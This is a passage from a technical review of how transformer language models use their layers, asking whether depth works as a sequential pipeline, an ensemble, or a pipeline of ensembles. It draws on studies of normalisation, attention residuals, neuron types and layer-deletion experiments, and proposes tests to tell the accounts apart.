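Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, give a reason to doubt the evidence from shrinking steps. They trained transformers on pairs of artificial languages whose sentences come from trees of rules. The two languages in each pair share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, and differ in the lower ones, which stand for surface form. For a tree with four levels, the best possible next-token prediction takes seven sequential steps, three to infer the hidden symbols from the words upwards and four to work back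 down to the next word.

The 8-layer transformers seemed to follow this procedure. A linear map could predict the ideal procedure's intermediate results from the transformers' layers, in roughly the right order. The representations of sentences with the same meaning in the two languages were also most similar in the middle layers, where the shared rules apply.

Doshi and colleagues then varied the number of layers. When the transformers had more layers than the procedure needed, they kept the same similarity profile but stretched it over the whole depth. This conflicts with an assumption in the argument against compositional assembly, that a deeper model would repeat the shallow model's early layers and add new ones on top. The stretching is consistent with the match that Csordás and colleagues found between two Qwen models at equal relative depth.

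A hierarchical computation can thus look like a series of small, even updates. The experiment does not show what the extra layers contribute. They might average several attempts at the same step. The models were small, and Doshi and colleagues judged the stretching by the shape of the similarity curve, without deleting or reordering layers. The models still needed a minimum depth to predict well, as a sequential procedure requires.

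### Whether normalisation makes late layers weak

A rival account blames the way models are built and trained. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that late layers contribute little because of pre-layer normalisation. Each sublayer $f$ turns the stream $x$ into $x + f(\text{Norm}(x))$, and its derivative is

$$I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\, \text{Norm}(x)} \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}$$

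Normalisation divides by the size of the stream, so the last factor shrinks as the stream grows. If the stream becomes ten times as large, a change of the same size to the stream alters the sublayer's input by only a tenth as much. The derivative approaches the identity matrix $I$, so the layer passes changes in the stream along, but its sublayer's output hardly changes in response. Late layers would then look independent of earlier ones, like members of an ensemble, as a side effect of the growing stream.

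Sun, Song and colleagues prove that the stream's variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth, under simplifying assumptions that include independent and normally distributed weights and activations. They also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised the stream. With pre-layer normalisation, they could remove most layers after the first with little loss of performance. With post-layer normalisation, they could do this with the early layers but not the late ones. The placement of normalisation clearly affects which layers are weak, but it may not explain why models have weak layers at all, since both models had them.

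The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. It lowered perplexity from 17.0 to 15.7 in a model with a billion parameters. In a 130-million-parameter model, it cut the final layer's output variance from about 175 to 25, and removing late layers did more damage than it did without the scaling.

Scaling the inputs also makes the late layers' initial writes smaller, so it is not obvious why it should strengthen those layers. If the writes start out at right angles to each other and their lengths are proportional to the scaled inputs, the 32nd write is 9% as long as the sum of the previous 31, compared with 18% without scaling. Any benefit has to come from what the layers learn during training.

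*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that the remedy did not increase the use of late layers in longer training runs. The models had 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 200 and 400 billion tokens. At both sizes, scaled models reached their best performance at earlier layers than the standard ones, and at 1.7 billion parameters their loss was no better (1.97 compared with 1.96). Sun, Song and colleagues had trained their billion-parameter model on only 8.9 billion tokens, so the scaling may mainly speed up early training.

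The models that were deepened during training by copying their middle layers kept pre-layer normalisation. They ended with about the same loss as the standard model but used their late layers more. In a task that required tracking the values of variables, the standard 1.7-billion-parameter model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the accuracy of the deepened models kept rising up to the last layer. The better of the two deepening methods also raised the score on math word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%. Pre-layer normalisation therefore does not necessarily make late layers idle, and models with similar average loss can use their depth differently.

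*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that layers in deeper models with pre-layer normalisation were less effective and more redundant. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared models with up to 512 layers. With a shared learning rate, models with standard pre-layer normalisation stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while LayerNorm Scaling began to harm performance beyond 96 layers. Models using the paper's own method kept improving up to almost 512 layers.

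Averaging would make the gains from extra layers shrink, but it would not make results worse, so the setback at 512 layers must have another cause, possibly the learning rate. When the LayerRoPE experiments tuned the learning rate for each method, LayerNorm Scaling still broke down with depth, but the paper does not list standard pre-layer normalisation among the methods that broke down.

### Changing how the layers are added

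If the plain sum limits how models use depth, changing it should help. *Attention Residuals* gives the formula for the weighted averages that Kimi K3 uses in place of the sum. Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of sublayer $i$. The input to sublayer $l$ is then

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} \propto \exp\big(w_l \cdot \text{Norm}(v_i)\big)$$

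The vector $w_l$ is fixed after training, but the weights vary from token to token because the outputs $v_i$ do. Each sublayer's weights add up to one, so depth alone no longer makes the stream grow.

The Kimi Team compared several ways of combining outputs in a 16-layer model:

| Input to each sublayer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.766 |
| Fixed weights, from the earlier DenseFormer design | 1.767 |
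| Attention to the last eight outputs and the embedding | 1.764 |
| Attention residuals with weights that ignore the content | 1.749 |
| Several parallel streams | 1.747 |
| Attention over sums of four sublayers each | 1.746 |
| Attention over all earlier outputs | 1.737 |

Access to only the last eight outputs gave almost no benefit, so much of the gain comes from using earlier ones. The trained model still gave most weight to the immediately preceding output, with some for the embedding and a few distant layers. If layers only supplied equally good estimates of the same answer, equal weights would be best and selecting among the outputs would help little. The improvement therefore suggests that layers use particular earlier outputs. But more than half of it remained when the weights did not depend on the content, and some of that may come from controlling the size of the stream.

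The largest comparison used a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any token. Attention residuals raised its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4, and on a mathematics test from 53.5 to 57.1. Scores on MMLU and the trivia test TriviaQA rose by only one or two points. The Kimi Team take the larger gains on multi-step tasks as a sign that later layers can build on earlier results more easily. However, the score on GSM8K, which also requires several steps, rose by only 0.7 points.

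With computation and active parameters held fixed, the best ratio of width to depth fell from about 60 with the plain sum to 45 with attention residuals. If the parameter count is proportional to $m^2L$, where $m$ is width and $L$ is depth, the best model has about a fifth more layers. This supports the idea that the plain sum wastes some depth, but the change is modest. Refitting the depth exponent with attention residuals would be more informative. An exponent well above 1 would suggest that the plain sum had been limiting the benefit of extra layers.

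Hyper-connections, the design with several parallel streams that DeepSeek-V4 uses, improved the loss by a similar amount. Peng, Rai and colleagues (*Ablate and Rescue*, 2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams to find out whether the streams hold the same information. They set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this reversed.

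Restoring a single stream removed between 58% and 84% of the KL divergence, averaged over layers. Peng and colleagues interpret a large reduction from restoring either stream in a pair as redundancy. In other pairs, one stream removed more of the divergence than the other. With streams 1 and 3 missing, restoring stream 3 removed 82% and restoring stream 1 removed 67%, even though the two held similar representations.

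These percentages overstate the redundancy, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance. Suppose two streams contribute equally and neither can replace the other. If their contributions point in the same direction, removing both causes four times the divergence of removing one, so restoring either recovers 75%. If the contributions are at right angles, restoring either recovers 50%. Many of the measured values fall between 50% and 75%. Even if streams do overlap, that is not evidence that layers repeat one another's work, because every layer can write to all four streams.

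Recurrent depth means running one block of layers repeatedly with the same weights. Liu and colleagues mention 2025 work on it by Geiping and colleagues as a design that seems to exploit hierarchical structure better. Recurrent depth also tests averaging more cleanly than ordinary depth does, because a block that ignored its earlier passes would repeat the same error each time, and the errors would not cancel. However, as in Ng's experiments with repeated layers, a gain from repeating the block could also mean that a single pass had added too little.

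## The hybrid view: lower layers as a pipeline, upper layers as an ensemble

Several measurements on language models change near mid-depth, so the lower half of a model might work as a pipeline and the upper half as an ensemble. In this hybrid view, layers in the lower half build on what earlier layers have produced, while layers in the upper half use the lower half's output but hardly depend on one another.

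The claim about the upper half has a simple mathematical form. If $M$ is the last layer of the lower half, then

$$h_L \approx h_M + \sum_{l=M+1}^{L} g_l(h_M)$$

Under the hybrid view, every upper layer could read $h_M$ instead of the stream that reaches it without changing the output much. Calvo González and colleagues came close to testing this when they ran layers 17 to 27 of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B in parallel. Perplexity rose by half, so the approximation is rough even when applied to only part of the upper half.

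The hybrid view seems to have no single originator, because different researchers have argued for different parts of it. For language models, Csordás and colleagues come closest to the full view. They found that early layers of Llama strongly affect later ones, and they describe the layers in the second half as mostly independent. Lad and colleagues also place an ensemble in the second half. Jastrzębski and colleagues explicitly divided networks into lower layers that form new representations and higher layers that refine them, but they studied image networks. Layers that refine a representation also depend on one another, so the higher layers in this division are not an ensemble.

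Other researchers accept both views without assigning them to different layers. The Alignment Forum post *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* describes the residual stream throughout the model as both an accumulating output and a channel through which components communicate.

### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues propose four stages, based on GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

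| Stage | Rough position | Proposed task | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Combine the tokens of a word or name | Severe harm from deletions and swaps; attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features such as a word's meaning in context | Probes improve while the logit lens shows little progress |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into next-token predictions | Prediction neurons appear; the logit lens approaches the final output |
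| Residual sharpening | Roughly the last tenth | Remove unlikely candidates and leftover features | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; MLP outputs grow |

Detokenization is necessary because a tokenizer may split a word such as "shenanigans" into several pieces. Lad and colleagues compared texts that end in a four-token word with texts that do not, to find attention heads that put such words back together. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces to the last one. The last piece attends most strongly to the first, a pattern missing from the other texts.

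To study feature engineering, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. At that peak, the logit lens still spread its probability over many tokens. They infer that the model has built the features by then but has not yet used them for prediction. However, the plain logit lens misses much of what lower layers contain, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

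Lad and colleagues found some support for the sharpening stage through an intervention. When they ran blocks of five layers from the second half twice, the model's final predictions became more concentrated on a few tokens. Most of the other signatures are observations of where in the model something occurs, so they suggest an order of tasks but do not test whether one stage needs the result of another. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different routes.

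### Prediction and suppression neurons

An MLP neuron with activation $a_i$ adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is its vector of output weights. Leaving out the final normalisation, its direct effect on the logits is

$$a_i W_U w_i$$

which is a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. Lad and colleagues classify neurons by the shape of the list $W_U w_i$. A prediction neuron sharply raises the logits of a few tokens and barely affects the rest. A suppression neuron sharply lowers a few.

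Kurtosis and skew can identify them automatically. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values dominate a list, and the sign of the skew shows whether those values are mostly positive or negative. Suppose a neuron raises 50 of 50,000 tokens by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Its list has a skew of about 32 and a kurtosis of about 1,000, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. A neuron that lowers the same tokens by 1 has the same kurtosis and a skew of about −32.

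In 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around mid-depth. Their density peaked at about 85% of the depth, after which suppression neurons outnumbered them. The distance between the logit lens's prediction and the final one fell fastest where prediction neurons became more common. The best-performing Phi models had far more of both types than GPT-2 or Pythia, with nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer.

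Neurons that promote the same token can work like a vote because their effects on its logit add up. Adding $b$ to a logit multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$, so these effects combine like separate pieces of evidence. Suppose 101 neurons each indicate whether the next token ends in "-ing", and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and about 97% of the time after ten neurons are removed. If all 101 always gave the same answer, the majority would be right only 60% of the time.

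Lad and colleagues used the same ending to look for such a vote in the 48-layer GPT-2. They trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing" from the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons. Probes on the best single neurons, which were suppression neurons, did about as well as the model's own predictions. Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than probes on any single neuron and sometimes better than the model.

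So the neurons carry different information about the same question, as a useful ensemble requires. But the probe learned how to weigh them from labelled examples, and the model may combine them differently. The result also fits a pipeline, whose steps would be more informative together than alone. Deleting the neurons one at a time and in groups would be a better test. If they work as an ensemble, the damage should grow slowly at first, and deleting one neuron should not change the activations of the others.

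Suppression neurons might fail that second condition. They can belong to an ensemble, as votes against a token, if the text itself activates them, but not if an earlier layer's prediction does. Lad and colleagues' classification uses only output weights, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Researchers at Anthropic found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, according to the post on mental models. Such a neuron erases a direction in proportion to how strongly it is present in the stream. If a prediction neuron were missing, it would erase less, as McGrath and colleagues observed in late MLPs, and the vote would look more robust than it is.

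### Other ways to divide the depth

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe language models as forming early guesses and refining them in later layers. They applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top choice was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early choices had changed by the last layer.

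The guesses may partly come from the lens. Its correction includes a constant vector, which is trained to match the model's final predictions. If an early layer contains little useful information, the best constant reproduces the overall token frequencies. Gupta and colleagues tested the lens and concluded that it does reflect the information available in early layers. But early layers could lack information without making a guess that later layers improve.

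They also ran an experiment that does not need the lens. While Pythia-6.9B answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU, they replaced the residual stream at the last position with one from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative". The model still answered A, B, C or D if they made the replacement in an early layer, but it answered with a sentiment label if they made it in a later layer.

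Some switch of this kind is inevitable, because the stream after the last layer determines the answer by itself, so the informative result is where the switch happens. It came at about the layer where, according to the lens, all the valid options had reached the top of the ranking, usually within the first half of the model. So the model first determines the form of the answer and then selects among the options. The experiment doesn't show whether the upper layers make that selection by voting or by revising one estimate.

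The depth at which a prediction emerges also varies between tokens. In a multi-token answer such as "New York City", the lens detects the first token at a much later layer than the others. It detects function words and punctuation at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. A boundary at mid-depth may therefore be an average over tokens with different boundaries.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different three-part division, in which the first 20% of layers mix information between tokens, the next 65% compress it, and the last 15% refine the prediction. Compression begins when the stream's vector at the first position, which usually holds a special token marking the beginning of the text, grows much longer, sometimes by a factor of 1,000 or more.

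Many heads then place most of their attention on the first token. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to contribute cannot give every token a weight of zero. But the vector it extracts from the first token is close to zero, so attending there adds almost nothing. If most heads in the middle layers do this, little information moves between tokens.

The long vector also explains the compression. Put the streams at all positions into a matrix, one row per token, and let $p_1$ be the share of its total squared length that lies along a single direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

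$$p_1 \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

Here $c$ is the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the other vectors' squared lengths, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, $c$ is about 1,001 and $p_1$ is at least 0.999, even with $\alpha = 0$. One token can therefore make the matrix look compressed even though the other tokens' vectors have lost nothing, so the measure is a poor guide to how much processing the middle layers do.

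The effect on attention is better established. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP writes at the first position in Llama 3 8B. At least 85% of heads in the affected layers normally use the first token as an attention sink, and none did after the removal. A single early write therefore controls the behaviour of heads in much later layers. But this write is nearly the same for every text, so it works more like a fixed setting than an intermediate result.

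Attention still moves information after the middle layers. In the "Mary" circuit of the 12-layer GPT-2, heads in layers 8 to 11 move the information that decides the answer. The compression phase may also depend on the design of the attention sublayer. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) finds all three phases in an ordinary transformer, but suggests that gated attention may weaken or remove compression, the middle phase. A gate scales a head's output up or down depending on the input, so the head can stay inactive without a sink.

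Lombardo and colleagues find similar boundaries using the geometry of a trained lens. For each layer of eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models, they identified the directions in the stream that the lens corrects most and compared them between neighbouring layers. The similarity rises over the first 20% of the depth, stays fairly level for the next 59%, and falls over the last 21%.

During the first phase, the share of positions where the lens ranks the model's eventual choice first rises from 20% to 35%. It reaches about 56% in the second phase, although the plain logit lens still ranks that choice first at no more than 10% of positions. In the last phase, the layers' writes are up to ten times as long and lie in fewer directions, and the plain lens begins to work. Lombardo and colleagues interpret the phases as gathering candidates, choosing among them, and converting the chosen one into a form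 that the unembedding matrix can decode.

The method looks for exactly one boundary in each half of the model, so it could only have found three phases. Lombardo and colleagues checked that a curve with a single peak fits the similarities well, but they did not intervene on the models. The phases therefore describe changes in geometry, and the tasks they assign to each phase remain interpretations.

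| Account | Main boundaries, as a share of depth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid view | About 50% | Effects of layers on later layers |
| Lad and colleagues | After the first few layers, about 50%, about 90% | Deletions, attention, probes and neuron types |
| Gupta and colleagues | Usually by 50% on multiple-choice tasks | Tuned lens and activation patching |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | 20% and 85% | Length of the first token's stream, attention |
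| Lombardo and colleagues | 20% and 79% | Directions that a trained lens corrects |

### A model with no attention in its upper layers

If the upper layers only convert features into predictions, they may not need information from other tokens. In *SHISHULM*, Kumar and Srinivasan (2025) tested this by training models without attention in the upper layers. They started from MobileLLM, a family of small language models that follow Llama's design.

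Removing attention from the top layers made the models worse. But when Kumar and Srinivasan added MLPs at the top to restore the number of parameters, the models matched the originals, as long as at least half of the attention sublayers remained. They kept two thirds and trained models of five sizes on 50 billion tokens each. In another version, each pair of neighbouring MLP-only layers shares one set of weights. The table shows perplexity on held-out text.

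| Parameters in original | Original | No attention in upper layers | Also with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 14.55 | 14.44 | 14.67 |
| 350 million | 12.49 | 12.60 | 12.91 |
| 600 million | 11.70 | 11.65 | 12.00 |
| 1 billion | 11.03 | 11.03 | 11.30 |
| 1.5 billion | 10.67 | 10.54 | 10.75 |

The changed models also generate text faster, with 10–60% lower latency. Their average benchmark scores are slightly higher at every size. Most of the gain at 125 million parameters, from 37.6% to 41.3%, comes from one yes-or-no test, BoolQ. Without it, the averages are 37.6% and 38.3%. On WikiText, another body of text, their perplexity is slightly worse at three of the five sizes. Overall, the two designs perform about equally well.

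This is good evidence that small models can do without attention in their upper layers. It agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that late layers have little effect on later tokens. But because Kumar and Srinivasan trained the models from scratch, the lower layers could have learned to do work that upper attention does in an ordinary model. The benchmarks also mostly use short questions, and lacking upper attention might hurt performance more when a model has to retrieve details from a long document.

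The result supports a division between layers that move information and layers that process it in place, but the design does not test whether the upper layers form an ensemble. Their MLPs still run one after another, and each can use what the previous one wrote at the same token, so the upper layers could still be a pipeline.

The shared weights do not by themselves show that neighbouring layers do the same thing. Kumar and Srinivasan introduced them partly because neighbouring MLPs have similar distributions of weight values, but two matrices of independent random numbers from the same distribution are also similar by this measure, although they compute different things. The small loss from sharing is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. One set of weights may be enough because the layers repeat one operation on an improving input, or the model may have more parameters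 than it needs there.

### Problems with a two-part division

The last layers are a problem for the claim that the upper half is an ensemble. They are often sensitive to deletion, but this alone doesn't show that they depend on one another, because the vectors they add to the residual stream also have unusually large norms.

Swapping is a better test here, because swapping independent layers in an ensemble would change nothing, however large their writes were. But swapping the last two layers severely harmed Pythia, though not GPT-2. In most of the models Kim and Lim tested, the strongest dependence between neighbouring layers was also close to the top. The claim therefore fits the layers between mid-depth and the last few better than the whole upper half.

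Some tasks need successive steps even in the upper layers. The "Mary" circuit takes its last two steps in layers 8 and 9 and then layers 10 and 11, out of 12. A larger model has more room for such a chain and might complete it lower down. But the circuit shows that the upper half of a transformer can work in sequence.

The lower half is not purely a pipeline either. Voita and colleagues found that token detectors in different lower layers cover different parts of the vocabulary, with no sign that one detector builds on another. The lower layers of Qwen 3 32B also seem to make little use of what other lower layers computed at earlier tokens.

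The extreme fragility of the first layer is weaker evidence for a pipeline than it appears. If layers 2 to 16 all depended on layer 1's output but not on one another's, deleting layer 1 would still ruin the model, even though no chain would be longer than two steps. Groups of layers provide better evidence. In Pythia and OLMo, Kim and Lim found that the connected components for groups of four layers were largest in the lower layers. These components cannot arise if the layers depend only on layer 1.

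Together, the deletion and swapping experiments suggest three zones, with a robust middle between two fragile ends. Sun and colleagues also distinguish the lower and final layers from a fairly uniform middle. The change that Csordás and colleagues found at mid-depth divides the robust middle in two. That gives roughly the four stages that Lad and colleagues describe, so their account fits the evidence better than a simple division into halves.

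### A pipeline of ensembles

The main alternative to the hybrid view is that a transformer is a pipeline of ensembles. Groups of similar layers carry out successive steps, and the layers within each group share the work of its step. Later groups depend on the output of earlier ones, in the upper half of the model as well as the lower half.

Lad and colleagues' overall position is closer to this than to the hybrid view. They describe inference as "an ordered composition of specialized computational regimes", and ensembling is only one of these. The "Mary" circuit has the same structure on a smaller scale.

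Liu and colleagues propose groups of this kind to reconcile their evidence for averaging with the evidence that layers have different functions. A model may need far fewer functions than it has layers. Adding layers would then enlarge the groups and reduce the error within each one, without adding steps.

They illustrate this with the Space Needle experiment. They added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and then restored the stream at one position and layer at a time. They tried this on six Pythia models with 6 to 36 layers, but only the largest gave a usable result, because the others assigned almost no probability to "Seattle" even without noise. In an earlier group of the largest model's layers, restoring the stream at any of the three positions in "The Space Needle" brought back much of the probability of "Seattle". In a later group, restoring it at "downtown" did the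 same.

The earlier group is evidence of sequential computation. The model predicts "Seattle" from the stream at "downtown", so a vector restored at "Needle" can help only if attention in a later layer reads it, not by passing straight to the output at its own position.

The later group is less informative, because some of the recovery there is guaranteed. Restoring the stream at "downtown" after the last layer gives back the original prediction exactly, whatever the layers do. The depth at which restoration begins to work is more useful, since it shows when the necessary information has arrived from the other tokens.

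The number of layers in each group also doesn't show how many of them took part in the step, because each restored vector contains everything added up to that layer. If layer 10 alone retrieved the fact and layer 20 was the first to read it, restoring the stream after any layer from 10 to 19 would work. Those ten layers would look like an ensemble even though only layer 10 had contributed.

Liu and colleagues infer from the fluctuations within each group that several layers share the knowledge. But the fluctuations could also mean that the layers in between temporarily add things that interfere with it, and some of the fluctuation may be due to chance, because they used only one prompt and one sample of noise. Their inference has some independent support from editing experiments they cite, in which Meng and colleagues changed a model's stored facts more successfully by editing a group of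 layers than by editing one.

### How to tell the two apart

Deleting layers cannot reliably distinguish the hybrid view from a pipeline of ensembles. In a small model of the Dallas example, layers 1 to 4 each add a quarter of the result "Texas". Layers 5 to 8 each read how much of "Texas" is present and add a quarter of that amount to the answer "Austin". Both groups are ensembles, and the upper group needs the lower group's result.

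| Intervention | Amount of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Delete any one layer | 0.75 |
| Run layers 1 to 4 in parallel and add the writes | 1 |
| Run layers 5 to 8 in parallel and add the writes | 1 |
| Run layers 3 to 6 in parallel and add the writes | 0.75 |

Every deletion does the same harm, so deletions don't show where one group ends. Running four layers in parallel does show the boundary, because it does harm only when the four layers span it. When layers 3 to 6 run in parallel, layers 5 and 6 read the output of layer 2, which contains only half of "Texas".

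On the hybrid view, the lower layers form a chain, so running layers 1 to 4 in parallel would break it, but any stretch of upper layers could run in parallel with little harm. If the model is instead a pipeline of ensembles, some stretches in the lower half should also run in parallel without harm, and running some stretches in the upper half in parallel should be harmful if that half contains more than one ensemble.

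A researcher could look for these boundaries by running a few consecutive layers in parallel and moving that stretch through the model one layer at a time. They should measure how much the writes inside the stretch change, since later layers may mask the damage in the output. The prompts should all require the same steps. If different tasks have their boundaries at different layers, averaging over general text would make the change look gradual even if each task had sharp boundaries.

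A second test is how the groups of layers change in deeper models. Liu and colleagues compared their result with published maps for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have from 28 to at least 44 layers, and found that both groups widened roughly in proportion to depth. Lombardo and colleagues found uneven growth. By their fitted slopes, 36 extra layers in a Qwen 2.5 model add about 4 layers to the first phase, 32 to the middle phase and none to the last. In OLMo 2, the numbers are about 9, 22 and 4.

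These findings are compatible if the groups in the Space Needle experiment lie mostly in the middle phase. Researchers could repeat the parallel test on models of different depths from one family to find out whether the extra layers enlarge existing groups or add new steps. If the number of harmful boundaries stayed the same while the harmless stretches between them grew, the extra layers would be joining existing ensembles. New boundaries would mean that the deeper model has a longer pipeline.
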